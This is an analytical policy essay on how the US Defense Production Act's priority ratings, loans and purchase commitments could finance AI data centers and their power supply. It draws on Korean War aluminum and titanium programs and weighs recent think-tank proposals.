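# The Defense Production Act as a Model for Building AI Computing Capacity in the United States

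## How the Defense Production Act finances new production

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a United States law that lets the president direct private industry, and pay for its expansion, for the sake of national defense. Congress passed it in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and has renewed it more than fifty times since. The act comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because hardware, much of it electrical, is in short supply. Companies that build data centers for AI want power plants, gas turbines and transformers sooner than manufacturers can deliver them, and manufacturers have reason to hesitate before building new factories for a boom that may not last. The act contains tools for roughly this situation, though using them involves a good deal of procedure.

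### What survives of the 1950 law

*The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the law to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which gave the executive branch broad control over industry during the Second World War. Much of that authority had lapsed by the time fighting began in Korea, and the Truman administration wanted it back. The new act had seven titles. In 1953 Congress let four of them expire, which dealt with requisitioning property, controlling wages and prices, settling labor disputes and restricting credit.

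Titles I, III and VII of the Defense Production Act remain in force. Title I lets the government put chosen orders ahead of all others. Title III finances new production. Title VII contains the definitions and general provisions, including an expiry date for most of the act that Congress has to keep extending. A stopgap funding law most recently extended it to December 11, 2026, and changed nothing else in the act (Congressional Record, 2026).

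Anyone who invokes the act must tie the action to "national defense", a term Congress has broadened considerably. The 1950 definition covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other department "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense". Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009. The current definition includes "programs for military and energy production or construction", so a power plant can qualify even if no military base uses its electricity.

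Energy also has a second route to Title III support. Section 106 of the amended *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) designates it a "strategic and critical material", which makes it eligible for the support Title III offers such materials. Under the same section, the designation creates no new power to mandate how fuel and electricity are allocated or priced.

The Act's definition of national defense names neither chips nor data centers, so an official who wanted to finance them would have to argue that they serve a military program or count as critical infrastructure. The terms are loose enough that either argument seems possible. Grabow (2026) objects to this looseness in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, writing that administrations of both parties have subsidized favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". He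 is right that the definition has grown, but Congress expanded it by amendment, and for energy at least, the president does not need to stretch it.

### Reordering a queue, or lengthening the production line

Under Title I, the government can issue a rated order, which a supplier must accept, with limited exceptions, and fill before its other orders. Orders rated "DO" take priority over unrated orders, and orders rated "DX", which the government reserves for a few programs, take priority over both. Officials can also attach a rating to a contract between two private companies, such as a contractor and its parts supplier. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A supplier is not liable for delays that compliance causes its other customers.

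The Department of Defense puts a rating on virtually every eligible contract, according to Neenan and Nicastro. In 2001, the government used Title I to get natural gas to utilities facing blackouts. Congress added a separate power for energy projects in 1975. Before using it, the president must find that the equipment or services are scarce, critical and essential to the energy work, and that the work cannot reasonably go ahead without the order.

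Title I cannot directly increase production. If a company builds fifty large turbines a year and has orders for a hundred, a rating on ten of those orders gets ten customers their turbines early and pushes the other ninety back, but the company still builds fifty a year. Title I also provides no money, so the customers who wait bear much of the cost. It suits a short emergency, or a buyer whose needs are small relative to the whole market. If AI developers make up a large part of the demand for turbines, giving them priority mostly means taking turbines from other people who also need electricity.

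Title III is meant for cases where there is too little production capacity. It offers a company money, or a promise of money, to add capacity that it would not add on its own or would add too late. This is slower than a rating, which affects orders a factory already has, because a new factory must be built before it can deliver anything.

### A Title III project, step by step

A project under section 303, the main part of Title III, starts with a presidential determination. As the section stands in the U.S. Code, the president must make and explain three findings in writing, and cannot delegate the task. The first is that the material, industrial resource or critical technology item is essential to the national defense. The second is that US industry "cannot reasonably be expected" to provide the needed capability "in a timely manner" without government action. The third is that purchases,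 purchase commitments or other action under the section are "the most cost effective, expedient, and practical alternative method" of meeting the need. Congress added the third finding and the ban on delegation in 2014.

The second finding is especially relevant to AI infrastructure because industry is willing to make turbines and transformers but is making them too slowly. The words "in a timely manner" let a president act on the basis of delay alone, without having to show that the market has failed altogether.

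Next comes the choice of instrument. Title III spreads these over three sections, and the conditions differ:

| Instrument | Where it stands | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Section 301 | Promises a private lender to cover a default |
| Direct loan | Section 302 | Lends to the company itself |
| Purchase | Section 303 | Buys output for its own use or for resale |
| Purchase commitment | Section 303 | Promises now to buy output later, often only what the producer cannot sell elsewhere |
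| Government equipment | Section 303 | Installs its own machinery in a private plant, and may later sell it to the owner |

The table omits grants because section 303 does not list them. The section authorizes subsidy payments only for certain domestically produced materials whose producers face high costs or a temporary rise in transport costs. A grant to a manufacturer has to rest on broader wording, most naturally the president's power to make provision "for the development of production capabilities". The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), notes that the section does not explicitly authorize equity investments either, although the Department of Defense relied on it in 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company.

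Whatever the instrument, the recipient has to be a "domestic source", meaning a business in the United States or Canada or, in certain circumstances, in Australia or the United Kingdom. A transformer factory in Ohio could qualify, but a chip plant in Taiwan could not, even if American AI companies depend heavily on it.

Third, before acting under section 303, the president must notify the Senate banking and House financial services committees in writing of the shortfall and the findings. These committees oversee the act because it once covered credit and prices. If a proposed action would bring the government's outstanding actions on a shortfall above $50 million, the government must also notify the committees of that action, wait 30 days, and have authorization from an act of Congress. The limit applies to the total for each shortfall, so splitting a large project into small contracts does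 not avoid it. Loans and guarantees above $50 million require notice but not a new law.

The $50 million ceiling is very low for heavy industry. Congress has at times raised it for a single product, allowing $106 million for radiation-hardened electronics in 2002, $200 million for them in 2003, and $85 million for high-purity beryllium in 2009. Title III would be a slow way to expand production if every transformer or turbine project had to wait for its own law.

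The president may waive section 303's rules on findings, notice and the $50 million ceiling during a national emergency declared by Congress or the president. Without a declared emergency, the president may still waive them by personally determining that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that "would severely impair national defense capability". The Congressional Research Service reports that presidents have used the waiver "with some regularity". President Biden used it in February 2023 for certain supply chains, and President Trump used it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026.

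A House bill, H.R. 7688, would abolish the waiver, drop the requirement of an act of Congress for large projects, and raise the notice threshold to $100 million. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill as of August, and the existing rules still apply.

The last step is payment, which a waiver does not help with. Title III projects draw on the DPA Fund, a Treasury account that the Secretary of Defense currently manages. Under the U.S. Code's section on the *Defense Production Act Fund*, the account receives what Congress appropriates for it and what the government earns from section 303 transactions, such as reselling goods. The money does not expire, but the balance at the end of a fiscal year may not exceed $750 million, and any excess returns to the general Treasury. The limit excludes money that officials have already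 committed to projects and money that Congress appropriated during that same year. Officials therefore have until the end of the fiscal year after a large appropriation to commit all but $750 million of it, which makes it hard to build up a reserve for a long industrial program.

The size of the fund has depended almost entirely on current crises. The standing authorization is $133 million a year. Since fiscal year 2020, Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities, including $10 billion in a single pandemic relief law. For fiscal year 2027, the Department of Defense has requested about $30.4 billion, with critical chemicals, strategic materials and missile production among the largest items.

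### The "without regard" clause

Section 303 also has a provision that is very important to later proposals. Purchases, commitments to purchase and sales "may be made without regard to the limitations of existing law" for up to ten years, in the quantities and on the terms the president deems necessary, including payment in advance.

The sentence covers purchases, purchase commitments and sales, but does not mention loans, guarantees or the installation of equipment. It is subject to the rules on findings, notice and the $50 million ceiling, unless the president has waived them. It also does not override section 1341 of title 31, part of the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. Before paying above the market price or buying at an expected loss on resale, the government must determine either that it could not effectively increase supply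 more cheaply or on better terms, or that it needs the purchase to secure supplies from overseas. There is dispute over which "limitations of existing law" the sentence overrides, and whether they include environmental review.

### A hypothetical purchase commitment

The purchase commitment is the least familiar of these instruments, and a hypothetical example shows why a government might choose it. Suppose a transformer factory costs $500 million to build. Over its life, after running costs, it will earn $900 million if demand lasts and $200 million if demand fails. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected return is $550 million, $50 million more than the factory costs.

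Lenders still refuse, because they do not share in the profits. A bank that lends the full $500 million gets back its principal and interest if demand lasts, but only $200 million if it does not. To break even on average, the bank would have to collect $800 million when demand lasts, which means interest equal to 60 percent of the loan. Shareholders would earn more than the bank if demand lasts, but they would be accepting an even chance of losing $300 million for an average gain of $50 million.

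Now the government promises to buy enough unsold transformers to bring the factory's earnings up to $500 million. For simplicity, this example assumes the government can do nothing useful with the transformers it buys.

| In millions of dollars | Earned from customers | Paid by the government | Left after building cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand lasts | 900 | 0 | 400 |
| Demand fails | 200 | 300 | 0 |
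| Average | 550 | 150 | 200 |

The promise removes the bad case, so the bank can lend. It has a 50% chance of costing the public nothing, and its expected cost is $150 million, which looks like a bargain for a factory worth $500 million.

A loan guarantee would cost the government about the same in this example, since it would owe the bank the missing $300 million if demand failed. But outside a declared national emergency, the president may approve a guarantee only after finding, among other things, that the borrower's prospects and collateral give a "reasonable assurance of repayment". A factory with an even chance of failing would struggle to meet that test, but Section 303 sets no such test for a purchase commitment.

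The bargain is less good than it looks, though, because the whole $150 million goes to the factory's owner, whose average gain rises from $50 million to $200 million. A tougher negotiator could ask the owner to pay the government $300 million if demand lasted. The expected public cost would then fall to zero, and the owner would still gain $100 million if demand lasted and break even if it didn't.

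The example also leaves out interest, delay and uncertainty about the odds. It ignores that the owner has less reason to look for customers once the government has agreed to be the buyer of last resort. It also covers only one factory. Ten such commitments to companies that all depend on AI demand would cost nothing if the boom continued and $3 billion all at once if it ended, rather than a steady $1.5 billion.

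The largest omission from this calculation is that some owners would have built their factories without government support. In those cases, the government takes on an expected cost of $150 million and gets no additional transformers. If that is true of half the factories it supports, the expected cost of each additional factory doubles to $300 million. Officials cannot easily identify these cases, because every applicant has a reason to say that its project will not go ahead without help.

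## What Title III built in the Korean War and afterwards

During the Korean War, the government made purchase commitments to whole industries. Aluminum producers found other customers for most of their metal, while titanium producers relied mostly on the government. The two programs show how the effects of a purchase commitment depend on whether demand lasts.

### Building on top of the civilian economy

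President Truman signed the act on September 8, 1950, but made little use of it at first, according to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history for the US Army War College. Truman created an agency to stabilize wages and prices but left industrial mobilization to a weak planning board. That changed after Chinese forces entered the war in late November. On December 16 he declared a national emergency and set up the Office of Defense Mobilization (ODM) under Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, who had helped run war production in the 1940s. Wilson supervised nineteen agencies that dealt with prices, wages, materials and production.

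In the Second World War, car factories had switched to making weapons. This time, Truman and Wilson wanted to keep the factories that made cars, refrigerators and televisions running, so they planned to add new defense plants to supply much of the extra military output. Wilson promised in a radio address that the country would still make more cars in 1951 than it had in 1948.

The new plants needed steel, copper, aluminum and machine tools, all of which were scarce. By the summer of 1951 the backlog of machine-tool orders was 22 months long, and toolmakers resisted expanding while the government capped their prices. Congress amended the act that year to stop the government from building and running defense plants itself, so the government had to work through loans and contracts with private companies.

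By the second quarter of 1952, military deliveries had reached $8 billion, six times the rate of June 1950. Annual investment in new plants and equipment across the economy rose from $17.8 billion in 1950 to $24.1 billion in 1952. Bell counts the mobilization as a success, and these figures support that judgment, but Title III was only partly responsible. Military spending more than tripled over the same period, and companies with full order books had reason to expand even without loan guarantees.

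### Aluminum

In October 1950 the government called for another 500,000 tons a year of aluminum capacity, mainly for aircraft. The smelters alone would cost about $500 million and need 1,500 megawatts of electricity, according to *The war and consumer economies* (Hanners, 2017), a chapter of a history of the aluminum industry. Power was hard to find, and four of the ten smelter projects that the Interior Department listed a year later included their own power plants. Those four accounted for two-thirds of the planned tonnage.

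ODM announced the terms in December 1950. Producers could sell the output of their new plants commercially, and the government would buy any unsold output at published prices. In return, producers had to fill government orders before commercial ones. The government's contracts with the three big producers, Alcoa, Reynolds and Kaiser, covered about 3 million tons of aluminum over five years. Samuel Anderson, an official at the Defense Production Administration, wrote in 1952 that a main reason for these guarantees was to help the companies finance new plants.

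The companies also received "certificates of necessity", which let them deduct most of the cost of a new plant from their taxable income over five years. Only Reynolds used government-guaranteed loans, which it repaid by July 1955.

| Company | Cost of expansion | Guaranteed loans | Cost eligible for five-year write-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, 1950–51 | About $360 million | None | $265 million |
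| Reynolds, 1950–55 | $194.6 million | $76.75 million | 81.7 percent |
| Kaiser, 1950–57 | More than $250 million | None | About 81 percent |

Construction was fast once it began. Kaiser broke ground on a smelter at Chalmette, Louisiana, in February 1951 and produced its first metal there ten months later. But according to Time, Reynolds's president complained to a House subcommittee that the government had waited three months to call for more capacity and then cut his company's share from 150,000 tons to 100,000.

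The aluminum industry added 613,000 tons of annual capacity between 1951 and 1954. Output rose from 720,000 tons in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954, according to *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a report on the law's renewal by the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The military needed much less aluminum by then, but civilian buyers took about 1.3 million tons in 1954, so the government had to buy little. By July 1957 it had bought about 200,000 tons from Alcoa and Kaiser under the wartime contracts.

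Senator A. Willis Robertson objected that producers were importing aluminum from Canada while selling their own surplus to the government. Alcoa replied that it had signed its Canadian contract in 1953, when aluminum was scarce. The government then negotiated to subtract much of the imported metal from the surplus it had to buy, which Robertson later said had saved taxpayers $90 million. One would expect this problem with a purchase commitment, because it gives producers only a weak incentive to find other customers.

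The official in charge of the contracts warned in 1957 that the government might have to buy another 680,000 tons of aluminum for $340 million. Demand weakened, and by 1965 the government held 766,000 tons in its DPA inventory alone, with more in the national stockpile. But it could sell the aluminum years later. It sold 326,000 tons in 1966, as the Vietnam War raised demand, and more than 1.2 million tons in 1973 and 1974. By 1976 only 31,500 tons remained in the stockpile.

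### What to credit to Title III

The three expansions in the table cost about $805 million. Guaranteed loans covered just under 10 percent of that, and the five-year write-offs applied to about 78 percent. The write-offs came from tax law rather than Title III, though companies often received them along with Title III aid.

This kind of write-off delays taxes but does not cancel them. Suppose a plant costs $100 million and lasts 20 years. Its owner would normally deduct $5 million a year. With a certificate covering 85 percent of the cost, the owner could deduct $17.75 million a year for the first five years and $0.75 million a year after that. At a 50 percent tax rate, the owner would pay about $32 million less tax over the first five years and $32 million more over the next fifteen. The certificate is worth about as much as an interest-free loan that grows to a third of the plant's cost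 and is then gradually repaid.

That is generous, but it helps only if the plant or the company's other business makes a profit to deduct from, whereas a purchase commitment pays out when customers disappear. Alcoa and Kaiser raised their money without loan guarantees, but their lenders could see the purchase contracts, which covered nearly three-quarters of Alcoa's expansion. Within Title III, the purchase commitments therefore explain the new capacity more plausibly than the loans do.

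The commitments and the write-offs still cannot be credited with all 613,000 tons, the most they could have added together. Alcoa had already begun a $300 million investment program in 1949, before the war. The Canadian producer Aluminium Ltd. offered to sell more metal to the United States without any subsidy if Washington guaranteed it access to the market. In 1955, after the wartime program had ended, Kaiser announced a further $280 million expansion because it expected American consumption to more than double in ten years. Most likely, a growing civilian market would eventually have paid for the capacity, but federal help kept it inside the United States and got it built several years sooner, which is a large advantage in a war.

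Materials controls, by contrast, moved metal between users without producing more of it. Officials cut civilian use of aluminum by 35 percent from January 1951, and the military share of consumption rose from 5 percent in 1950 to 28 percent in 1952. The controls also helped new plants indirectly, because the Office of Defense Mobilization (ODM) rationed steel, copper and aluminum and steered scarce materials toward defense construction.

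The government bought materials for the national stockpile under a separate 1946 law. The stockpile's value rose from $1.15 billion at the end of 1949 to $4.02 billion at the end of 1952. These purchases gave producers a large customer but did not require anyone to build, because the government could buy from existing mines and smelters as easily as from new ones. Officials also put surplus metal from Title III contracts into the stockpile, so the two programs overlapped.

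### Titanium

Titanium was a much younger industry. In 1950, American companies made only 75 tons of titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal. Aircraft designers wanted titanium because it is light, strong and resistant to corrosion, but it had no large commercial market.

The government therefore took on more of the risk. Time's *Titanium to the Fore* reported that Du Pont received a $14.7 million loan, a fast tax write-off, and a promise that the government would buy the plant back if new technology made it obsolete within a few years. Crane, a maker of valves and plumbing fittings, got an advance of up to $24.9 million for a plant that could make 6,000 tons of titanium a year. That was about six times the country's output the year before, according to Time's *The Busy Plumbers*.

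In 1953 ODM argued that using as much titanium as forecast would take half of the Air Force's budget, according to the metallurgy magazine Advanced Materials & Processes (2015). The metal's supporters contested this, and ODM eventually set a goal of 37,500 tons of sponge a year.

Titanium output reached 14,000 tons in 1956, after about $215 million in federal loans, purchase contracts and research grants. The program succeeded in tonnage, but Time's *Fiasco in Titanium?* (1957) reported that the government was buying more than 90 percent of that year's output and that the plants it had supported were running at about half capacity. Early titanium parts had torn or failed in flight. The best alloys cost $18 a pound, while stronger stainless steels cost $2.

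The military then canceled a missile and an experimental fighter that would have used a lot of titanium, and slowed production of the B-52 bomber, whose engine had taken more than half of all finished titanium in 1956. The Air Force had warned producers of a shortage in 1957, according to the National Academies' *Background of the U.S. Titanium Industry*, but the market collapsed in 1958 as strategy shifted from crewed aircraft to missiles. *Advanced Materials & Processes* reports that Crane's titanium venture shut down and that Du Pont closed its plant in 1962. By 1966, only two of the original producers and one small newcomer were left.

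Aluminum's wider range of customers explains much of the difference between its results and titanium's. In 1950 aluminum went into appliances, buildings, vehicles and machinery, and none of these uses took more than a quarter of it. A single model of bomber engine could take half the country's titanium. A purchase commitment covers a temporary gap in demand very well, but it cannot create other customers for the metal.

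*The Titanium Decade* (Mesthene, 1962), a RAND study, found that more than half of the program's cost to the government had gone to subsidizing the creation of an industry. Mesthene argued that the government should have rewarded research and development directly, instead of through production orders. That criticism seems right, because titanium's main problems were technical. But the program had lasting results. The surviving companies supplied later military and commercial aircraft, and in the early 1980s American producers still met most of the country's needs, although the Soviet Union and Japan had overtaken them in titanium sponge production.

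### The bill

Agencies paid for Title III projects with money they borrowed from the Treasury, so they did not have to wait for Congress to fund each one. In 1951 Congress limited this borrowing to $2.1 billion, more than $25 billion in today's prices. According to Bell, the government backed more than 1,700 loans worth over $4 billion before the arrangement ended in the 1970s. Their total could exceed the borrowing limit because borrowers repaid the loans and guarantees needed no cash up front.

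Most of the estimated losses came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which bought the metals. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Production Act Progress Report—No. 45* (1965) gives the agency's running estimates of what its programs would finally lose:

| Date | Estimated eventual loss |
|---|---|
| September 1951 | $55 million |
| June 1953 | $614 million |
| June 1954 | $1,003 million |
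| June 1956 | $666 million |
| June 1964 | $1,409 million |

Interest on the Treasury borrowing accounts for much of the later increase, and GSA put the total interest cost at $546 million. The loss estimates were not final, because they also depended on the price officials expected the metal to sell for. Metal prices were rising when the committee met in October 1965, and demand from the Vietnam War was making some of the old surpluses useful.

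Other purchases looked like poor choices regardless of price. The government owned manganese ore in Montana that was only 25 percent manganese, and an official told the committee "we might just as well leave it there". When a senator asked how he would dispose of it, the official said he did not know. DPA money also went into a nickel plant in Cuba that Fidel Castro's government later seized.

Some of the waste came from a change in war plans. The government had been preparing for a long war, but in June 1958 ODM decided to stockpile for a three-year emergency, which cut the value of its targets from $8.5 billion to $4.4 billion. The government kept receiving metal under contracts signed on the old assumptions.

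By 1973 the borrowing limit no longer covered the program's loans and interest, and a report to the committee predicted that the fund would run out by March 1974. Congress replaced the borrowing with ordinary appropriations. Title III then had to compete for money in each year's budget, and it shrank. From fiscal year 2010 through 2019, Congress appropriated a total of about $952 million to the DPA Fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. That is less than half of the 1951 borrowing limit, even before adjusting for inflation.

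### From synthetic fuel to transformers

The act returned to large-scale industrial policy after the Iranian revolution of 1979 disrupted oil supplies, when President Carter used it to support synthetic fuels, mainly oil and gas made from coal and shale. The Energy Security Act of 1980 provided billions of dollars and created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. The military would have had the right to buy most of the new output. President Reagan cut the program, and Congress ended its financing in December 1985, so a large domestic industry never developed. As with titanium, the case for the investment depended on a forecast, in this case that oil would stay expensive, but prices fell in the 1980s.

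The Navy later tried something similar on a smaller scale. It obtained $210 million under the DPA to develop biofuels for ships and aircraft, but the fuel was expensive and Congress cut the funding.

Reagan's administration preferred to use Title III for military technology, including microelectronics, fiber optics, composite materials and machine intelligence. The projects were narrow, and Title III supported seven of them for the Department of Defense between 1985 and 1994, according to the Hudson Institute. Composite materials from this period went into helicopter rotor blades and tank armor, and work in the 1990s produced electronics that withstood more radiation and used less power. The government was a natural customer for these products and needed them in modest quantities. In 2023 it returned to electronics, granting about $96 million to three companies for printed circuit boards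 and related products.

The COVID-19 pandemic brought much more money and much faster results. Congress provided $1 billion in March 2020. In April the government invested $133 million in N95 mask production at 3M, Honeywell and a third company, and $75.5 million in swabs for test kits. In May it invested another $126 million in 3M's masks. The AFRL (2020), the Air Force laboratory whose program office managed the awards, reported that the awards tripled manufacturing capacity for test kits and added 450 million N95 masks a year and 20 million swabs a month. Companies would have added some of this capacity anyway, but they had good reason to fear that demand would vanish when the pandemic ended.

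The Department of Defense also used pandemic money to support its regular suppliers. In June 2020 it announced about $320 million for companies that made ships, jet engines and other equipment, including $2 million for a company that made fabric for Army dress uniforms. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 222 Title III investments from fiscal years 2018 to 2024, worth about $3.2 billion.

In 2022 President Biden issued determinations that let the Department of Energy use Title III for transformers, solar panels and other energy equipment. Later that year, the Inflation Reduction Act provided $500 million for DPA projects, available only until September 2024. Transformers are still scarce, but demand has also risen, so the effort may have helped. Even so, $500 million spread over several industries was unlikely to end a national shortage.

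Agencies also now rely mostly on grants and seldom use purchase commitments or loans, according to the Hudson Institute. A grant lowers the cost of building a factory, but it does not protect the owner if customers disappear. That protection was the main attraction of the aluminum contracts. The institute found no comprehensive study of whether DPA money had strengthened the industries that received it.

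### Did the wider scope weaken the act?

Bell argues that the broader definition of national defense has made the act a "panacea" for national emergencies and less effective at preparing the country for war. In 2018, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it 1,343 times. He suggests removing "emergency preparedness" from the definition, funding disaster relief through separate legislation, and creating a central office like the one Wilson ran.

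The case for the wider scope is that the government cannot predict which shortage will matter next. The Hudson Institute notes that broad definitions let agencies respond more quickly and flexibly to new threats. In 2020, officials facing a shortage of swabs did not have to wait for Congress to pass a new law. Civilian and military industry are also hard to separate. The aluminum program, for example, worked largely because civilian customers kept the smelters busy after the war.

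Bell is persuasive about the loss of central direction, but the wider definition is probably not the main cause of the act's decline. FEMA's orders use Title I, so they don't draw on the Title III budget, and the pandemic work had its own appropriations. The big losses came earlier. Congress let the economic controls lapse in 1953, the government merged ODM into another agency in 1958, and the borrowing authority ended in 1974, twenty years before Congress added emergency preparedness to the definition. Staffing is a more current problem. The Hudson Institute reports that the Defense Department's DPA offices are often understaffed and lack the expertise to judge many of the projects companies propose.

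## Proposals to use the act for AI data centers and their power

The fullest plan for using the DPA to build AI infrastructure comes from the Institute for Progress' *Compute in America*, a three-part series that the Washington think tank began in June 2024. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta make the case for the DPA in the third part, published in early 2025. They propose that the government create "Special Compute Zones", where it would help companies quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A cluster is a group of linked computers, possibly spread over several sites, that can work on one job, such as training a model.

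### Why 5 gigawatts

The computation used to train the largest AI models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers can meet some of that growth by training for longer or using their chips more efficiently. But the Institute for Progress calculates that the two together would reduce the cluster size needed by a factor of 11 at most, and eighteen months of growth would cancel out that reduction. Fist and Datta therefore expect the largest clusters to need about 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, as much as several nuclear power plants produce.

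Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center. A data center using Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over the chip's four-year life, while the electricity for each chip cost about $550 a year. A developer could pay double for power and raise its total costs by only 5 percent. Delay matters much more than the price of power, because better chips come out every year. Chips this expensive also have to run day and night, so they need firm power.

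Firm power is slow to build. A gas plant can be built in as little as three years, but turbines are scarce. The Institute for Progress reported that GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, was sold out beyond 2030, though it relied largely on a social media post and interviews with two industry experts. New transmission lines take ten years on average, and federal environmental reviews can also take years. A gas plant may also take up to 20 years to pay for itself, and its AI customer could move elsewhere long before then.

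Fist and Datta worry about two kinds of rival. China is developing its own AI, and the state-owned Bank of China committed $140 billion to AI data centers and related industry. The Gulf states want to host American companies' clusters and can offer cheap fuel and money from their sovereign wealth funds.

Some of the series' figures are out of date. Fist and Datta compared 20 to 130 gigawatts of new global demand for AI power by 2030 with 30 gigawatts of new American generation, and concluded that most new AI capacity would have to be built abroad. Their American figure came from a 2021 government outlook, but the country added roughly 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 alone, according to *Build AI in America* (2025), a report by the AI company Anthropic. Most new American capacity is solar and wind, so this did not end the shortage of firm power, but AI companies have not moved abroad either.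 The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, and that its projects moved faster than those in most other countries. It still called the lead fragile, because constraints from the grid, permitting and political opposition were tightening.

Clusters have also grown. In early 2025 the institute estimated the largest at about 100 megawatts, a fiftieth of 5 gigawatts. According to the Carnegie Endowment, by mid-2026 a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic appeared to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined. Anthropic expects to need 5 gigawatts for one training run in 2028, two years before the institute's date.

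### Power in exchange for security

Special Compute Zones would go where companies can build quickly, such as federal land, old coal sites, existing nuclear sites and areas with good geothermal resources. An "AI data center czar" would coordinate the agencies involved. In return for help with power and permits, companies would have to protect their models from theft.

The Institute for Progress argues that companies spend too little on security because one that spent enough to keep out Chinese state hackers could fall behind rivals that did not. The spending would make commercial sense if the government gave faster access to power only to companies that met a high security standard. Federal aid already carries such conditions. Recipients of smart-grid grants in 2009 had to carry out cybersecurity plans, and the Commerce Department can take back semiconductor subsidies from companies that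 break its rules.

Fist and Datta list existing federal standards that companies could adopt, but think these fall short against the most capable attackers. They also want intelligence agencies to test data centers with simulated attacks, help screen staff and track hardware shipments.

The bargain works only if companies need the government's help. A company that can get power without that help has little reason to accept expensive security conditions. The institute also recommends general rules to speed up permitting, which would weaken the bargain because companies would lose less by refusing the conditions. The government would have to reserve some valuable benefit, such as scarce federal land with good grid connections, for companies that accept the conditions.

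### Who waits when AI goes first

The institute's quickest tool is Title I, under which the government would put ratings on orders for gas turbines, high-voltage transformers and switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits. It could also rate orders for parts and materials, such as the special steel in transformer cores. Fist and Datta write that this could "accelerate production" of such components. A rating can speed up a transformer whose maker is waiting for steel, but only by diverting steel from another buyer's transformer.

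These proposals do not discuss which customers would wait longer if data centers got priority. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) quotes a GAO report on semiconductors, which warns that priority for defense may come "at the expense of some other customer", such as a maker of lifesaving medical equipment. For turbines, the customers who wait would probably include electric utilities. Owners planned to retire 74 American coal plants, with 35 gigawatts of capacity, by the end of 2029. A utility whose new gas plant opens two years late may have to keep an old coal plant running.

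A priority rating for one AI cluster might be tolerable, but ratings for the whole industry would disrupt everyone else's plans. Anthropic expects American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, more than all the capacity the country added in 2024.

Turbines go to whoever ordered first, even if another buyer needs them more, and some early buyers could wait at little cost. AI companies could pay those buyers to swap places, and they can afford to because electricity is a small part of their costs. Anthropic suggests a similar approach for connections to the electric grid, with places in the queue auctioned and some of the proceeds going to the projects that give theirs up. With a rated order, a company takes the place without paying for it. Ratings are easier to justify in an emergency too sudden for such deals, or as a temporary measure while new factories are built.

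### Loans, land and environmental reviews

The institute proposes using Title III, mainly its loans, to increase supply. The loans would help finance power plants that banks avoid, such as small modular reactors and enhanced geothermal plants, which pump water through fractured hot rock.

These projects can cost far more than expected, which was mostly not a problem for the 1950s aluminum smelters, and a promise to buy the output does not protect the owner from that risk. NuScale, the first company to win US approval for a small modular reactor design, had an agreement to sell power to a group of utilities in Utah. When materials prices and interest rates rose, NuScale asked the utilities to buy a larger share of the output at a price about 50 percent higher. They refused, and the project was canceled. The government can share this risk through loans or direct investment, but not through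 an ordinary purchase commitment.

However, the DPA has little money to lend. The institute also recommends an Energy Department program for reusing old energy sites, which at the time had authority to guarantee $250 billion in loans. Title III therefore appeals more for its legal advantages than for its funding. Fist and Datta hope DPA loans could carry security conditions and avoid slow environmental reviews.

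They are more confident about geothermal power on federal land than the evidence then allowed. They estimate that 5 gigawatts would take 1,500 wells, which the drilling industry could easily manage because it had drilled far more in each major shale region over the previous five years. But the estimate assumes that every three wells produce 10 megawatts. A pilot project by Fervo, a leading geothermal company, had produced 3.5 megawatts, and nobody had shown that the technology worked at utility scale.

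Their proposal for "categorical exclusions" is more modest and looks more practical. Under NEPA, an agency can decide in advance that a type of action has little environmental effect and needs no detailed review. The Energy Department cannot pay out a loan until it finishes its review, so the developer of a reactor may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design and licensing first. If the department excluded design work, test drilling and early purchases of materials, it could pay out the loan in stages. Full environmental impact statements completed in 2012 had taken 4.6 years on average, while exclusions at the department typically took a day or two. Other environmental laws, such as the Clean Water Act, would still apply.

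### Can the act override environmental and state law?

Fist and Datta read the "without regard" clause much more broadly. They argue that it probably lets agencies streamline or skip NEPA reviews for important data centers, and that it could let the government override state environmental rules and local zoning. They concede that DPA projects have needed NEPA reviews so far.

The clause does not fit their plan well because they apply it to Title III lending, which it does not mention. Dodge cites it as a way around procurement rules for purchases. The government could replace the loans with purchase commitments, but the clause would then cover only the purchase. A data center on federal land would still need a lease, which is a separate federal decision with its own review.

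It is also unclear whether NEPA is one of the "limitations of existing law" that the clause sets aside. NEPA requires an agency to study the effects of a decision but does not forbid the agency from going ahead. A court might still accept that a review lasting several years limits a purchase in practice. The Institute for Progress writes that courts have read similar clauses broadly, but it cites no decision on this clause.

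Federal help itself causes some of the delay. A privately financed data center on private land may not need a NEPA review, but a federal loan can trigger one. In that case, an override would mostly remove a burden that the loan had created.

The institute's other legal arguments have weakened or were weak to begin with. It cites *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court case, to suggest that courts may limit the remedies for an incomplete review when national security is at stake. But that case concerned a site where the Navy would neither confirm nor deny storing nuclear weapons, and a commercial data center involves much less secret information.

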